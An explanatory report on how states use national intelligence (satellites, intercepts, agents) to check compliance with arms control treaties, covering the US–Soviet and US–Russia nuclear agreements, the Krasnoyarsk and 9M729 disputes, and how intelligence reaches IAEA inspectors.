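# National intelligence as evidence of treaty compliance, and its unequal distribution among states

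## What is national intelligence evidence, and which states can collect it?

States that sign an arms control agreement want to know whether the other parties are complying, and some can find out a good deal themselves. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union photographed each other's missile fields from orbit and could count silos without asking permission. A small state with no satellites may have just as much at stake in an agreement, but it has to rely on another government to tell it what weapons are deployed.

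National intelligence is information a government gathers for itself through satellites, intercepted communications, agents and intrusions into other states' computers. Governments have used it to check nuclear agreements for more than fifty years, at first between two states and later through international inspectors. It is also relevant to proposed treaties limiting artificial intelligence, since hidden computing sites may also be detectable by only a few states.

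### The kinds of intelligence

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, gives the standard vocabulary. Monitoring means collecting evidence about whether a party is keeping an agreement, and verification means judging from that evidence whether it is. For example, observing a missile base by satellite is monitoring, and concluding that the base holds more launchers than the treaty allows is verification.

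National technical means, or NTM, are the satellites, radars, listening stations and other remote collection systems of its own that a state uses to check another state's compliance without entering its territory. Several treaties between Washington and Moscow forbade interference with them. National intelligence is a wider category that also includes human agents, seized documents and cyber operations.

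*What is Intelligence?*, a public guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American agencies, lists six collection disciplines. Imagery, the one most familiar from arms control, includes radar and electro-optical pictures as well as ordinary photographs. An image can show that a country has dug new silos, or that trucks left a plant the week before inspectors came, but not what happens under a roof. Images also arrive much faster than they used to. The first American spy satellites, the Corona series, ejected canisters of film that aircraft caught in mid-air, whereas current satellites can send down pictures live, according to SatNews (2021), a trade publication.

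Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and electronic emissions. An intercepted call may connect a factory to a weapons ministry. Signals intelligence also includes the measurements a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. Analysts can use these to estimate the weight of the missile's payload, which would be uncertain from a photograph alone.

Human intelligence is information collected from people. ODNI notes that overt collectors such as military attachés and debriefers, rather than spies, do most of this work. A purchasing officer who defects can explain what a piece of equipment was for, which is hard to tell from a picture of a building.

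ODNI lists cyber intelligence as a mission of the American agencies but not as a separate discipline. For treaty purposes, it means entering another state's computers and copying files, such as purchase orders or a laboratory's floor plan. Signals intelligence in the older sense intercepts messages in transit, though the same agency often does both.

The remaining disciplines matter less here. Measurement and signature intelligence uses physical traces, open-source intelligence uses published material, and geospatial intelligence combines imagery with location data. Different kinds of intelligence can support one another. An image of a large windowless hall proves little, and neither does an agent's story about a secret plant, but if the story matches the hall, the two are stronger evidence together than separately. UNIDIR and VERTIC call this effect synergy and count it as a deterrent, because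 a government planning to cheat cannot be sure what evidence the other side already has.

### Alerting, directing and persuading

A government can put such material to three uses, and the standard of proof is different for each.

The least demanding use is to alert the government itself. Officials who read an ambiguous intercept can find out which station picked it up, how reliable that station has been, and whether other reports point the same way. They can then order more collection or raise the matter in private, even if they think the suspicion is only somewhat more likely than not to be correct. As UNIDIR and VERTIC point out, a violation that would threaten national security has to be detected early enough for the other parties to respond. Early signs tend to be weak, so waiting for certainty would often leave too little time.

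Intelligence can also direct inspectors to a place. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, describes national agencies and international inspection bodies as complementary. The agencies are more flexible and better at uncovering the first signs of clandestine activity, while the international bodies have the legitimacy to go on site and confirm or disprove an allegation. The tip has to be specific, such as the coordinates of a building, but it need not be proven. If it is wrong, the inspectors lose some days and some goodwill.

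Persuading other governments is much harder. They have not seen the raw material, they know that the accuser has its own interests, and some of them will be friends of the accused. Evidence that convinced a president may therefore fail to convince them even if the analysis is correct.

Much of the difficulty comes from the need to protect sources and methods, that is, how an agency obtained a piece of intelligence. *Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, describes how disclosure can damage the main kinds. If a government publishes the transcript of a telephone call, the target changes its channels. If it repeats what an agent reported, the target may expel, imprison or kill the agent. If it releases a satellite picture, the target learns that the site is under observation and can move or cover it. The damage varies. Publishing a satellite picture does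 little harm, for example, if the target already knows that a satellite passes overhead but lacks the money to put its programme underground.

A government can remove sensitive details before sharing intelligence, for example by blurring an image to hide how sharp its cameras are, or by summarising an intercept without identifying the speaker. Carnegie and Carson consider this a poor solution. With imagery, the fine detail that reveals the camera's quality may also be the detail the analyst used to identify the object. An outsider who sees only the blurred image would then have to trust the government's caption.

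Even when a government is willing to show everything, other states still have to authenticate the evidence. A diplomat from another state cannot tell from a satellite picture alone when or where it was taken, or whether anyone has altered it since, and the same is true of a recording or a copied file. The diplomat must either trust the government that supplied the item or look for confirmation elsewhere, such as a commercial satellite image of the same place on the same day or an inspector's visit.

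The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the famous case of successful persuasion. American photographs of Soviet missiles on the island won President Kennedy support at home and, as Carnegie and Carson recount, discredited a Soviet pledge to place no offensive weapons in the Americas. Within half a year, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was assessing the harm from the disclosures. One memorandum of March 1963 described American intelligence as "goaded into revealing so much about its workings" that the Soviets would know which mistakes to avoid. Later that month, the agency's director circulated a damage assessment concluding that the disclosures had impaired collection. An intelligence agency has reasons to overrate the harm from publicity, and these papers do not establish what Soviet commanders changed, but they do explain why the next request to publish would meet resistance inside the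 government.

UNIDIR and VERTIC consider transparency essential for effective verification, and they use "transparent" to mean freely available to all parties. Secret intelligence does not meet this standard.

### Who does the checking

In the simplest arrangement, each party checks the other. This suits two states of similar means, and the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union worked largely on this basis. According to UNIDIR and VERTIC, such bargains usually follow a rule of reciprocity, in which each party wants as much access as possible to the other's affairs but can expect only as much as it grants. The rule works well for inspections, because negotiators can set the same number of visits for both sides. It does not cover satellites or agents, because each party uses whatever it has. A treaty with fully reciprocal terms can therefore leave one side seeing far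 more than the other.

The alternative is an inspectorate, a standing international body that inspects on behalf of all parties with its own staff. Agreements with many members tend to need one, since most members could check very little by themselves. In 1978, at its first special session on disarmament, the United Nations General Assembly called for verification that satisfies all parties and lets them take part directly or through the United Nations system, using methods that do not discriminate between states. UNIDIR and VERTIC remark that nobody could apply all the United Nations' verification principles at once, because some of them conflict. The right to take part is also worth less to a state without its own means of verification.

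The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna has received national intelligence for longer than any other inspectorate. Its safeguards check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A state declares its material and facilities, inspectors visit to take measurements and samples, and analysts compare the results with the declaration. A Director General heads the staff and reports to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board decides whether a state has broken its safeguards obligations, and it can refer the case to the United Nations Security Council. The IAEA has no spy satellites or agents of its own. Some of the governments that give its staff intelligence also sit on the Board that later judges the case.

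### How unevenly states can collect

Published budgets give a rough idea of the gaps in intelligence capacity between states. For fiscal year 2026 the US Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the National Intelligence Program, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. This programme pays for the whole of the CIA and for shared systems such as satellite imagery (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2025). According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*, a second programme, for the intelligence that military operations need, received $30.9 billion, which brings the total to $109 billion. The 2027 requests are higher, at $81.9 billion for the national programme (ODNI, *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program*, 2026) and $50 billion for the military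 one (Department of War, *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*).

Britain's three main agencies, which handle foreign intelligence, signals and domestic security, spent about £5.2 billion in the year to March 2025, according to the UK government's *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2024-25* (2025). At $1.30 to the pound, the American total is about sixteen times as large. The British figure excludes military intelligence, but adjusting for that would not close the gap. Britain is still among the strong collectors. Carnegie and Carson put the United States first and add Russia, China, India, Pakistan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Israel. They take this list from a magazine's ranking of spy agencies, so it reflects reputation more than measured capacity. Russia and China publish no comparable budget totals to check it against.

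Satellites are harder to count than money. The US Geological Survey's map *Countries with Earth Observing Satellites*, updated every quarter, includes only commercial and civil satellites, and SatNews notes that the number of spy satellites is not officially known. The consultancy Euroconsult estimated that only six countries launched dedicated defence satellites for observing the Earth between 2006 and 2015, EOmag reported, and it expected few newcomers in the following decade because of the cost and know-how involved. This market analyst's estimate is now old, and it covers launches over ten years rather than the number of states that had such satellites.

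More states have been buying since then. Payload's *State of the Space Industry 2026* (2026) describes governments that acquire one or two imaging satellites and supplement them with commercial pictures. Novaspace's *6,500+ EO Satellites to Launch by 2035* (2026), a consultancy's forecast, attributes much of the expected growth to defence users who want access under their own control. A state with one satellite still lacks the coverage of the leading states. The satellite passes over a given site only at intervals, and a government that knows its orbit can do sensitive work between passes. A large fleet leaves much shorter gaps.

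Commercial satellite imagery is probably the biggest change for states without their own satellites. Moric's *Capabilities of commercial satellite Earth observation systems and applications for nuclear verification* surveys systems that resolve details smaller than five metres and whose data anyone can obtain. At the coarse end of that range, a building is clearly visible but a truck is a blur. A foreign ministry with a modest budget can now check whether a building exists where another government says it does. The ministry still depends on the seller and the government that licenses the seller, and it must know where to look before ordering an image. There is no comparable open market for intercepted communications or reports from agents.

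Alliances give smaller states access to intelligence collected by large services. The best known is the Five Eyes, which joins the intelligence organisations of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Inzpire's *Intelligence Glossary*. New Zealand could never pay for a worldwide collection system, but it sees some of what such a system produces. A richer country outside the alliance may see none of it. Members still don't have equal access, because the state that collected a report can decide whether to share it.

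These figures measure only resources, and only roughly. UA.News' *Pentagon announces US military intelligence budget of $30.9 billion* notes that the American totals leave out some equipment that gathers intelligence as a secondary purpose, such as certain drones. The law requires the Director of National Intelligence to disclose the overall sum but not its breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much goes to monitoring treaty partners and how much to counterterrorism or support for troops. Nor can they tell from a budget whether the analysts are right or whether the government will share their findings. Most importantly, a budget does not measure access to a particular target. A neighbour that speaks the language and has sources across the border may learn things that a distant power with a hundred satellites misses. In 2018, Israeli agents, rather than those of the far larger American services,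 took Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran.

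## How do treaties between two states rely on each side's own intelligence?

On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow that gave national intelligence a legal role. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against ballistic missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), often called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced both texts, stopped the construction of new silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and capped missile submarines for five years. Neither agreement provided for inspectors. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, much research had gone into ways of verifying an agreement without entering the other side's territory, and the negotiators settled on national technical means (NTM).

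### What the 1972 clauses require

Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement are identical except for the name of the agreement. Each party is to check compliance using whatever national technical means (NTM) it has, within the accepted principles of international law. Each promises not to interfere with the other's NTM when they operate within those principles, and not to impede them through deliberate concealment.

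Neither text defines NTM, so what qualifies depends largely on the reference to international law. Satellites qualify, since by 1972 both governments tolerated the other's satellites overhead. A spy plane crossing the border would not, because a state controls its own airspace. The articles also don't protect an agent inside a missile factory, so both of these methods remain as risky as they were before.

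The ban on interference rules out jamming a satellite or blinding it with a laser. The American physicist Garwin and the Soviet physicist Sagdeev credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent for openly accepting national technical means (NTM) and forbidding interference with them. Later negotiators reused these provisions, including in the multilateral test-ban treaty of 1996 and in recent drafts of AI agreements.

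The ban on concealment has an exception for current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, which do not have to change. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could keep doing so, but a new cover over a missile silo would be suspect. The American delegation evidently worried about this exception. Six days before the signing, it stated for the record that it considered it important to apply the article to submarines being fitted out or at berth.

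Each side therefore gave up the right to hide its launchers from the other's cameras, which reduced the other's uncertainty about its strength, an uncertainty that might have been useful in a crisis. Neither side had to explain what its own satellites had seen. The two governments took doubts to a Standing Consultative Commission, where each could ask about ambiguous activity and voluntarily supply information. The commission had no outside judge. If a dispute stayed unresolved, a party that thought its supreme interests were in jeopardy could withdraw at six months' notice.

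These terms are the same for both parties, but they work only if both can collect intelligence. A party with no satellites or listening stations would have promised to leave the other's satellites alone and received in return a promise that protected nothing. If the other side had started covering its silos, the weaker party would probably not have noticed. Nor could it have threatened to do the same, since it had never been able to see the other side's silos.

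The two states need not be equally good at collecting intelligence. Soviet satellites were inferior to American ones in several respects, but Soviet analysts could also read congressional hearings and the American trade press. Each government could count the other's launchers well enough to notice a violation before it became dangerous, which was what mattered. American officials later adopted a similar standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond.

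### Designing weapons limits for satellites

The 1972 Interim Agreement limited missile launchers, meaning silos in the ground and tubes in submarines, because a satellite could find a silo but could not see how many spare missiles were in a warehouse. The two sides also agreed that modernisation would not enlarge a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 per cent. They could not agree on what made a missile "heavy", so the United States announced its own definition.

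Later treaties also required the parties to arrange their forces so that the other side could count them. The *START 1 Treaty* of 1991, the first of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, did this for mobile missiles, which are much harder to count than silos. When not on the move, road-mobile launchers had to stay in restricted areas of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each and no more shelters than the declared launchers needed. Training launchers had to differ from real ones in ways that NTM could observe.

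START I still allowed cover and concealment at ICBM bases, so a satellite might see only the roofs of the shelters. Displays partly solved this problem: on request, a party brought mobile launchers or heavy bombers into the open, where the other side's satellites could photograph them. The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* lists standard notices for when a party could not display an item, for instance because a bomber was under repair or a submarine was at sea. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had already let either side ask the other, up to six times a year, to open the roofs at a base for long-range mobile missiles and leave the launchers outside.

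Counting rules let each side use satellite images to calculate the other's warhead total under a treaty. START I attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile and prohibited the parties from testing or deploying a missile with more. An analyst who knew the type of missile could therefore calculate the total by counting silos. If a type was attributed ten warheads, fifty silos for it counted as 500 warheads, even if some of the missiles carried fewer.

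New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, replaced this method. It counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile. This gave a more accurate figure, but one that satellites could not obtain. For launchers, it relied on events visible from above. A new silo counted once workers first installed and closed its door, and a submarine's launchers counted once the submarine was first launched.

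### Missile test data

Analysts relied on telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits by radio during a test flight, for some important details that satellites and inspectors could not measure. *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), a fact sheet from the American Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, lists acceleration, temperatures and stage separation times among these measurements. Acceleration is thrust divided by mass, so if analysts know roughly how much thrust an engine produces, lower acceleration implies a heavier load. The signals also show when the missile releases its warheads, and how many.

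A state can encrypt its signals to keep the other side from reading them. The second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, allowed encryption unless it impeded verification. This rule was difficult to enforce because, to object to a particular encrypted signal, American officials would have had to explain why they needed it, which would have revealed what their stations could receive and how they used it. The two sides never settled the matter. When President Reagan abandoned the treaty in 1986, he cited Soviet encryption as one of the violations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

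START I was stricter. The testing party could choose what to measure on board, but it had to broadcast all the measurements it made. It could not encrypt or jam them, send them in a narrow beam that foreign receivers would miss, or store them in a capsule for later recovery. The treaty allowed exceptions for encrypted or encapsulated data on up to eleven tests a year. A protocol narrowed these exceptions and prohibited encrypting data about how the missile's stages, or the device that dispenses its warheads, were working.

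The parties also exchanged recordings. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, an official American commentary, describes what each had to hand over within 50 days of a test. Each tape came with an explanation of its format, including the number of bits in a word and words in a frame, so that the other side could interpret the digits. For the measurements needed to work out acceleration and warhead releases, the testing party also supplied the factors for converting the digits into physical values. It also had to calculate an acceleration profile for the whole flight, which helped the other side estimate the missile's throw-weight, the weight of the payload it could deliver.

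Interception was still necessary even with this exchange. A paper declassified by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, described the data the United States could collect under existing Soviet practice as "adequate but not robust". It recommended that the treaty at least hold the Soviets to their current transmitting power and signal settings, with exchanged tapes in addition. According to the official commentary, a party that recorded data in a capsule during re-entry also had to broadcast some measurements so that the other side could check whether the tape was genuine. A state without listening stations could have read the tape but would have had to trust that it was genuine.

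Other states could not see the telemetry tapes either, because the State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, an annex to START I, prohibits the receiving party from making them public unless both sides agree.

New START reduced the exchange of telemetry to an equal amount agreed by the parties. According to the American fact sheet, verifying the treaty did not require telemetry. This is largely because of the new counting rule. New START limited how many warheads were actually on deployed missiles, whereas tests show how many a type of missile can release.

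### What inspectors could add

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It let each side send inspectors into the other's missile bases and factories. Satellites were not enough to monitor the factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, where the Soviet Union could go on assembling the long-range SS-25 but had to stop making the banned SS-20. The two missiles had similar first stages, and satellite images showed only closed canisters on railcars. American monitors therefore stayed at the factory gate for years, with equipment for measuring and X-raying what came out, while Soviet monitors watched the gate of a plant in Utah.

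START I added many more kinds of inspection. Inspectors could compare a base with the figures its owner had declared, check that a destroyed facility had stayed closed, or confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than the number attributed to it. They could also visit certain suspect sites to check that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles. New START kept a smaller version of this system, which the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) describes as cheaper and less complex than its predecessor. According to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, the treaty allowed 18 inspections a year. The most important use of these inspections was probably to count the warheads on individual missiles.

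These inspections mainly confirmed what a party had declared. New START's inspectors could visit operating bases, other listed facilities and formerly listed sites. They could not have visited a missile factory that Russia had never declared, so the United States would have had to find such a factory through its own intelligence.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In mid-1983 American satellites photographed a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward. A powerful radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors defending the region around it. Such radars also take years to build, so a rule about their location gave the other side plenty of warning of a forbidden defence.

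The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border, the one with Mongolia, and faced north-east across Siberia. Satellite photographs could establish both facts, and the Soviet government did not deny them. It argued that the radar would track objects in space, and a statement attached to the treaty exempted radars built for that purpose from the limits on large radars. The dispute was then about the radar's purpose, which photographs could not show directly. American analysts replied that the radar closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars and pointed in a poor direction for following satellites. They could compare it with the other radars because they had years of earlier pictures.

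The United States raised the matter privately in the Standing Consultative Commission. In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and a year later it dropped the "almost certainly". Moscow, which could also observe what the other side was building, countered that new American radars in Greenland and Britain broke the same rule.

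In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress visit the radar site. They took photographs and found the radar unfinished and still years from operation. Construction stopped soon afterwards, and in September 1989 Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. The following month the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the ABM Treaty.

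American intelligence was right about the violation. Some officials in Washington also suspected that the Soviet Union was preparing a nationwide missile defence, but later Soviet accounts do not support this. According to those accounts, the radar was meant for early warning, and the planners put it near Krasnoyarsk because building on the frozen ground further north would have cost much more. The essential evidence had barely changed in six years, but the Soviet Union now had new leaders, who had their own reasons for admitting what their predecessors had done.

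### The 9M729 missile

The dispute over the Russian 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, was harder for outsiders to judge. The INF Treaty banned the missile if it could fly more than 500 kilometres, but its range could not be determined from its appearance. Its launcher also closely resembled that of a permitted shorter-range missile. INF inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, so inspectors could not examine the missile.

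American officials first raised their concerns with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014, but they did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. Russia denied that the missile existed, then later acknowledged the 9M729 and insisted that its range was legal. The United States maintained that it had given Russia enough information to identify the weapon, including the coordinates of tests and the names of companies involved, but the public saw none of the underlying evidence.

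The Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, gave the fullest public explanation of the US accusation in November 2018. The INF Treaty allowed tests of a cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was intended for ships or aircraft. According to Coats, Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile one. Either kind of test might have looked legal alone, but together they gave Russia a missile with a forbidden range that could be fired from a mobile launcher. To prove a violation, analysts had to show that both sets of tests involved the same missile. Coats did not explain how his agencies knew this, and any convincing explanation might have shown Russia which of its test ranges or communications they were monitoring.

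In January 2019 Russia held a public display of its own, showing journalists and foreign military attachés a launch canister and launcher and giving the missile's range as 480 kilometres. NATO states mostly stayed away. The display would not have settled the matter, because observers cannot tell from a canister how far the missile inside can fly.

Washington briefed its allies in secret, but for several years they were cautious. In July 2018 NATO leaders said that, without a credible Russian answer, the most plausible assessment was that Russia was violating the treaty. By December all the allies had endorsed the American conclusion. The Dutch government told parliament that it had confirmed the violation with information from its own intelligence services. This was more valuable than another endorsement of the American briefing, although the Dutch did not publish their evidence either. An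 ally without such services could either trust Washington or remain undecided, and its choice might depend on whether it remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

The United States left the treaty in August 2019. More tangible evidence emerged in October 2025, when Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that one of the missiles had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in making this claim, but other governments can examine missile debris for themselves. If the account is correct, it supports the American position on the missile's range, more than a decade after the first complaint.

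### Does symmetry produce strong verification?

The arrangements in these treaties were unusually demanding. *Trust but Quantify*, a recent study by Wan, Miars and colleagues, tries to measure how demanding by scoring 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The agreements come from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament in Uppsala, Sweden. START I scores highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran (the JCPOA) scores 48.82. At the other end, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, scores 18.82.

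The index combines six features of an agreement: the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, whether inspectors are independent of the parties, whether inspections happen automatically or can be delayed or refused, the provisions on NTM, and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2.0, while automatic inspections and phase coverage each have 1.5. Wan and colleagues give less weight to NTM provisions and inspectors' independence because they consider them institutional architecture that does not verify anything directly. They do not state the exact weights for these two features, but the online tool lets users change them.

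How dangerous the weapons are explains only part of the ranking. Agreements on high-risk weapons score on average 13.97 points more than those on low-risk ones, but there are many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the top scores to political symmetry between the United States and the Soviet Union, each of which had the incentive and the capability to demand strict checks from the other. Agreements among many states tend to have weaker checks, even for equally dangerous weapons.

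Symmetry between the parties fits the history of the 1972 clauses as an explanation, but the index does not test it, because none of the six variables measures how evenly matched the parties were. The three highest scores all come from agreements between Washington and Moscow, so the effect of symmetry is hard to separate from other features particular to that relationship. The JCPOA is a poor example of symmetry, because Iran accepted extensive inspections that the other parties did not have to accept in return. This suggests that pressure from stronger states can also produce intrusive verification.

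The index's low weight for NTM is another problem for anyone interested in intelligence. The index treats NTM as background architecture, which is odd because the United States and Russia use them to collect most of the information they need, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also scores an agreement's provisions, which may differ from what happens later. Participants produced the index during a two-day research event in April 2026, and it is best treated as a first attempt. Its ranking of START I above most multilateral treaties is plausible, but the decimal places in its scores mean very little.

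### What the two sides can still check

The last inspections under New START took place in early 2020, before the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. *After New START* (2026) reports that American officials still found Russia to be below the limits until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The State Department was more guarded in its report on 2023, finding no sign of large-scale activity above the limits but unable to determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout the year. National intelligence could apparently rule out a large violation but not a small one.

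The same is likely to hold now. The United States and Russia can still use satellites to count silos, watch submarine construction and photograph bombers on airfields. They can also see new bases under construction, though mobile missiles are harder to follow. Both can try to intercept telemetry. Neither can count a missile's warheads by satellite. Each has missiles that can hold more warheads than they carried under the treaty, so either could add warheads indoors, and the other would have to infer this from activity around storage sites or from intercepted messages.

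The parties have also lost the routine notifications that made satellite pictures easier to interpret. The European Leadership Network's *Life Without the New START Treaty* puts these at about 2,000 a year. If a satellite found a mobile launcher away from its base, a notification might have explained the movement, but analysts must now work it out for themselves. A separate 1988 agreement still provides for notice of ballistic missile launches, but not of the movement or number of weapons.

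New START's bans on interference and concealment have also ended. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that if an early-warning satellite is blinded, analysts could now suspect that an attack is under way. That danger is real, but the treaty was never the only restraint on interference. Each side still risks retaliation against its own satellites, and a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents requires them to notify each other of signs of interference with warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war.

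No replacement was close when the treaty ended. President Trump declined a Russian proposal that both sides observe the central limits for another year and called for talks that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). On the day the treaty expired, Axios reported that an informal understanding on the limits was still possible. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* noted that the report did not specify whether the understanding would include verification. A promise to respect the limits without data exchanges or inspections would leave each government relying on its own intelligence, roughly as in 1972, but with better satellites and no agreed protection for them.

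The loss is probably greater for the side with weaker intelligence. By most outside accounts, Russia has far fewer imaging satellites than the United States, so notifications and visits filled larger gaps in its knowledge, although the American government also publishes more about its forces. Other countries have lost information too. Nearly all the notifications were classified, but New START allowed the parties to publish total numbers of deployed missiles, bombers and warheads, and for years they did. For those totals, other countries must now rely on independent researchers' estimates or whatever Washington and Moscow choose to release.

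## How does a state's intelligence become evidence at the IAEA?

In the treaties between Washington and Moscow, each government collected and judged its own evidence. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, relies on IAEA inspectors instead. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. A government that suspects another of cheating can pass its intelligence to the IAEA, but other members of the IAEA's Board of Governors may see no reason to believe it. The IAEA's staff, known as the Secretariat, therefore try to use the intelligence to find evidence of their own.

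### What the legal texts allow

The IAEA's right to receive intelligence comes from Article VIII of its founding Statute. Under that article, members "should" supply whatever information they judge would be helpful, whereas they "shall" supply scientific results obtained with IAEA assistance. A government that knows about a secret enrichment plant in another country can therefore keep quiet without breaking the Statute, and the IAEA cannot demand the information.

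The drafters were probably thinking of scientific exchange rather than espionage, since the same article requires the IAEA to make members' information available in an accessible form, which it could hardly do with classified reports. Article VII better protects a government's secrets, because it forbids the Director General and the staff to disclose confidential information they learn in their work. It also forbids them to take instructions from outside the IAEA, so a state that provides a tip has no right to direct what they do with it.

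The main rules for inspections are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, which is the model for the agreements that NPT members without nuclear weapons sign. It gives the IAEA the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, but its detailed rules are much narrower. On routine inspections, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" and consult the accounting records.

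To go further, the IAEA needs a special inspection. Paragraph 73 allows one if the IAEA considers the information available from the state, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, inadequate for doing its job. The paragraph neither mentions nor excludes intelligence from other governments. In practice, a satellite picture of an unreported building can help justify a special inspection because it makes the state's account look inadequate.

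Even then, the IAEA has to consult the state and obtain access by agreement. If the two disagree, the state can ask the Board to consider the question, or either side can take it to arbitration. If the Board decides that action is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to act without delay, whether or not arbitration has begun.

Lawyers disagree about how binding such a call is. The 2013 Arms Control Law blog post *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?* argues that "call upon" only urges a state to act, so the state may lawfully refuse. It contrasts this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state must admit a challenge inspection unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The post also concludes that a refusal alone would give the Board no grounds to report the state to the Security Council. That seems too strong, because paragraph 19 of the model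 agreement lets the Board make such a report if it finds that the IAEA is unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons, and a refusal could easily lead to that finding.

Paragraph 5 of the agreement bars the IAEA from publishing what it learns through safeguards or passing it to any state, although the IAEA may give the Board specific information that the Board needs. A government that supplies a tip therefore has no right to a private account of what the inspectors found, but if it sits on the Board, it will see the report that goes to all the members. The agreement has no rule on whether the accused state may see the intelligence against it.

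The Additional Protocol of 1997 expanded what states declare and where inspectors can go. States that choose to join must declare much more, including research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of certain equipment and their plans for the next ten years. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the IAEA may request access to make sure that a facility has no undeclared material or activities, or to resolve a question about whether a declaration is correct and complete. Which ground applies depends on the type of facility.

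The Protocol allows the IAEA to ask for access to a place the state has never declared, to take environmental samples. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the request at a neighbouring location or in some other way. The IAEA normally has to give the state a chance to explain before it asks to visit. These powers let the IAEA follow up a tip, but the Protocol does not oblige other governments to provide one, and it does not bind a state that has not joined.

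### From auditing to searching

Before 1991 the IAEA mostly checked that no declared material was missing. Iraq showed that these checks revealed little about material and plants that a state had not declared.

Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at Al Tuwaitha, its nuclear research centre. Inspectors visited these but had no routine access to other buildings on the site, where Iraqi scientists were separating plutonium and testing equipment for enriching uranium. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history funded by the US Department of Energy, describes further plants elsewhere in the country that Iraq had never declared. Iraq was not yet required to report some of them. Under the rules of the time, a state had to describe a new facility only 180 days before it brought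 in nuclear material, so it could finish building a plant in secret without breaking its agreement.

According to Rosenthal and colleagues, this complacency may have come partly from a tacit assumption that national intelligence services would notice a hidden programme and tell the IAEA where it was. The services did not do this for Iraq, even in the year before the 1991 Gulf War, when several governments were tracking and blocking its purchases for gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Perhaps they had no locations to offer, since a service can know that a country is buying centrifuge parts without knowing which building inspectors should visit.

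After the war, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights in Iraq, and governments began to give them the locations of suspected sites. One tip concerned Al Tarmiya, which at least one government had suspected before the war. The first inspection team went there with instructions to look for gas centrifuges. The site was an enrichment plant, as the tip indicated, but it used electromagnets rather than centrifuges to separate uranium isotopes. Later tips led inspectors to hidden equipment and to a large store of documents about the weapons programme.

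Better intelligence alone would probably not have let the IAEA act sooner. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up the tip about Al Tarmiya a year earlier, because it would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection. Inspectors in Iraq could act on uncertain information only because Iraq had lost a war and the Security Council had imposed the inspections.

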